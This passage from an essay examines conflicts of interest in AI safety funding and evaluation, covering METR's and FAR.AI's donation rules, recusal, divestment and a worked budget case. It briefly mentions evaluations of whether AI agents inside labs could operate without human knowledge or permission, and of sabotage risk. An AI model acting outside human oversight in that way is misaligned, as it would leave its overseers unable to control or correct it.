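Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't remove the bias, and in some experiments it led advisers to exaggerate more. It also requires a definition of whose money counts. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* proposed counting anyone who still has a role at a leading AI company or keeps a significant portion of their wealth in AI shares. This would include former Anthropic employees who kept their shares, but not those who sold them. To publish how much of its funding comes from these people, a charity would have to ask donors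 about their investments, and some would object.

Recusal goes further, because it hands the judgement to someone without the tie. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly. At Coefficient Giving, lawyers read the staff's lists and recommend a remedy for each conflict, such as having the investigator inform the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Recusal often means losing expertise, since in a small field the person with the most ties may also know the most.

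Conflicts of interest are harder to manage when almost everyone has the same one. The Centre for Effective Altruism funds the EA Forum's moderation and employs some of its moderators. Sarah, the head moderator, posted the policy the team adopted in July 2025. Under it, a moderator with a conflict should let a colleague lead the case, especially if the conflict is large, but may still give an opinion. In cases about the Centre, a moderator the Centre does not employ should lead if possible, and the team should generally err against moderating criticism of the Centre. Sarah, who works for the Centre, acknowledged that she could still veto any decision. The moderators do not normally announce recusals, so users usually have to trust that they happen.

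When everyone involved in a decision has a conflict of interest, they can compensate by leaning against their own interest. For example, a grantmaker who advises Anthropic employees could decide in advance to recommend borderline applications from the company's critics. Some weak applications would then receive money, but the grantmaker would have less room to reject good ones because of the conflict.

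### Limits on money and shares

Capping income from one source limits how much an organisation can lose by annoying that source. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, sets its cap at 10% of annual revenue. According to *We are committed to transparency*, this covers income from for-profit AI developers and from charities that act on their behalf. FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish what it learns, and has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. A cap on company income may not cover gifts from Anthropic's staff, though, because they give as individuals. In March 2026, Transformer found that FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of leading AI companies.

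METR has tightened its limits on donations from people at AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI company employees if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. By March 2026, METR refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models).

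The new wording should cover an employee's donor-advised fund, since the employee directs the gift. It may not cover a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients. METR lists pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, among its supporters, so some employees' money could still reach it through them. METR would then depend much less on any one employee's approval.

Turning down gifts can be expensive for evaluators, because they compete with AI companies for staff. METR's fundraising post said that a lack of money somewhat limited its hiring. But METR's *Updates* reports that it secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR may have adopted its present rule only towards the end of that period or later, though it was already turning down some gifts. A less famous evaluator might find it harder to replace the money it refused.

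Some evaluators don't think refusing payment is the right model. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should learn from larger, established industries. For example, companies pay the accountants who audit them. A fee owed regardless of the findings is in one way safer than a gift, because the company can't withhold it after a bad report. But the company can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, and accounting relies on professional rules and legal liability that AI evaluation mostly lacks.

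Divestment addresses conflicts that come from what people own. Anthropic bars the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust from holding its stock directly. It could apply the same rule to employees who assess its models and pay them only in cash. If the cash were worth less than other employees' shares, good people would have a reason to avoid safety work. Most staff who already hold shares also could not sell them until the lock-up ends.

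People can give up roles as well as shares. Coefficient Giving discourages its staff from joining the boards of charities it funds, because board members owe those charities a duty of loyalty. It suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers or offer detailed feedback instead.

| Whose rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies or frontier company employees | Gifts from former employees who kept their shares, and free use of companies' models |
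| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as of March 2026 | No money from frontier AI companies, and currently none from their employees | Gifts from investors in those companies |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue from AI developers | Personal gifts from developers' staff |
| Epoch AI | Disclosure of company funding | Reliance on the companies it studies |
| Coefficient Giving | Yearly lists of ties, and no trading in restricted companies | Pressure to please large clients |
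| EA Forum moderators | A colleague leads the case | The Centre for Effective Altruism pays for moderation |
| Anthropic's trustees | No direct holding of company stock | Indirect holdings, and later jobs at the company |

A cautious organisation could combine METR's rule with the forum commenter's definition and refuse gifts from anyone who works at a frontier company or has much of their wealth in AI shares. That would close the largest gap in METR's rule, but it would also exclude some of the field's most generous donors, perhaps including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

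### Protecting critics

The same commenter suggested giving sensitive organisations reserves that last longer and independent protection against non-renewal. A donor who gives $2 million a year and decides every December whether to continue can punish a critical report within months. If the donor pays $6 million at the start, the organisation can publish freely for most of the next three years. The pressure returns as the grant runs out, unless an outside panel decides on the renewal. This remedy suits groups with a good record, because the donor gives up the power to stop funding an organisation that does its job badly.

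The commenter also wanted other donors to fund more red-teaming (deliberately looking for mistakes) of AI safety work, especially work that could affect donors from the industry. Paid critics have their own incentive to find faults, because one who never finds any may look like a waste of money. Funders can reduce this bias by choosing at random which reports to check and paying the same fee whatever the critic finds. Choosing critics with different views of AI also makes it less likely that they all miss the same mistake.

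### Ties that money rules miss

METR also depends on AI companies for access, because it can't test unreleased models without their permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this affected its assessment of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin to operate without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. METR also set itself a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main conclusions.

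A careful reviewer might have left those claims out anyway. The greater worry is that a company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn without the public ever learning that it had taken part.

Anthropic has had more control over METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in March that Anthropic could veto publication, and that METR hoped to limit this power to redactions in future. Anthropic still had a veto over the October review. A contract or law could guarantee METR access whatever it concluded, much as a long grant secures an organization's funding.

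Social standing is harder to regulate. Rowe tentatively suggested keeping it separate from wealth. He mentioned *Spheres of Justice*, in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that an advantage in one part of life, such as money, should not buy advantages in others, such as honour or public office. Rowe also wanted programmes for newcomers to stop reinforcing the idea of a cultural elite. To keep status and wealth separate, a conference could choose speakers without regard to their donations, and a fund could avoid giving grantmaking jobs to researchers who are already widely admired. The fund would lose some expertise, because those researchers are often the best judges of a project.

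An individual can more easily follow Marcus Abramovitch's advice to explain their decisions to an old friend who has no incentive to agree. The friend's job is to object, so the person doesn't have to rely on noticing their own bias. The friend should probably also work outside AI, since someone who shares all the person's assumptions will find less to object to.

Abramovitch also wanted people to publish much more of their reasoning. He felt that AI safety work increasingly happened in private documents and chat channels, while the public saw only occasional finished posts. Publishing lets strangers find mistakes in the reasoning. Michael Townsend replied that some promising grants involve sensitive details and high salaries, and he didn't know how much good they would have to do to justify the secrecy. Abramovitch answered that the standard for such grants should be much higher, though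 he had no formula for setting it.

### A worked case

Suppose an evaluator gets $7 million of its $20 million budget (35%) from Anthropic's staff and is about to review the company's safety case for a new model. The evaluator has $5 million in reserve, and its lead reviewer's husband works at Anthropic.

The lead reviewer directly influences whether the published review will call Anthropic's evidence adequate. The director does too, because she approves the final text and has to find the money for everyone's salaries.

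The ties include the gifts, the marriage and the evaluator's free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluator should separate the employees' own money from the company's match. If every gift came with a three-to-one match, employees gave $1.75 million and Anthropic gave $5.25 million, or 26% of the budget. An evaluator that refused company money but accepted staff gifts without asking about the match could end up with Anthropic as its largest funder.

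If the gifts stopped and spending continued, the reserve would last about eight and a half months. The number of donors also matters, because a single donor who gives $5 million could force layoffs by leaving, while seventy people who give $100,000 each are unlikely to all leave over one report.

No formula defines adequate evidence, so whoever makes the judgement has wide discretion. If Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, few outsiders could check that judgement. Disclosure alone is not enough when the tie to Anthropic is so large and there is so little outside checking.

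| Remedy | Yearly budget if nobody replaces the money | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the 35% figure | $20 million | All of the dependence |
| Appoint a lead reviewer without family at Anthropic | $20 million | Everyone's salary still depends on the gifts |
| Cap gifts from Anthropic's staff at 10% of income | $14.4 million | $1.4 million in gifts |
| Refuse gifts from Anthropic's staff | $13 million | The need for access to Anthropic's models |
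| Stop reviewing Anthropic | $20 million | A reason to be hard on Anthropic's rivals |

METR's earlier 50% limit would have allowed all $7 million, unless some of it came from senior decision-makers. Its present rule would allow none. A 10% cap is stricter than it looks, because refusing gifts also reduces the total used to calculate the cap. With $13 million from other donors, the evaluator could accept only $1.44 million from Anthropic's staff. To stay at $20 million under the cap, it would need $18 million from other donors, $5 million a year more than they give now.

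A combination is probably best. Before the review, the evaluator should publish the 35% figure, appoint a different lead reviewer, and ask another evaluator that receives no such gifts to read the same evidence and publish its own opinion. Anthropic would have to agree to share the evidence again. The evaluator could then give itself two years to raise the missing $5 million a year. It could ask its largest donors at Anthropic to pay for both years in advance, so they couldn't withdraw the money because of the review.

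If the evaluator cannot raise the money, it must either shrink or leave reviews of Anthropic to others. Shrinking to $14.4 million would cut its budget by more than a quarter. But if it kept the gifts and readers trusted its favourable reviews only as much as the employee's approval in the earlier example, those reviews would raise readers' confidence to 61% instead of 82%. A smaller evaluator that people believed might therefore be more useful. If it prefers to keep the gifts, it should also stop reviewing OpenAI and Google, because its donors may gain when Anthropic's rivals look dangerous.
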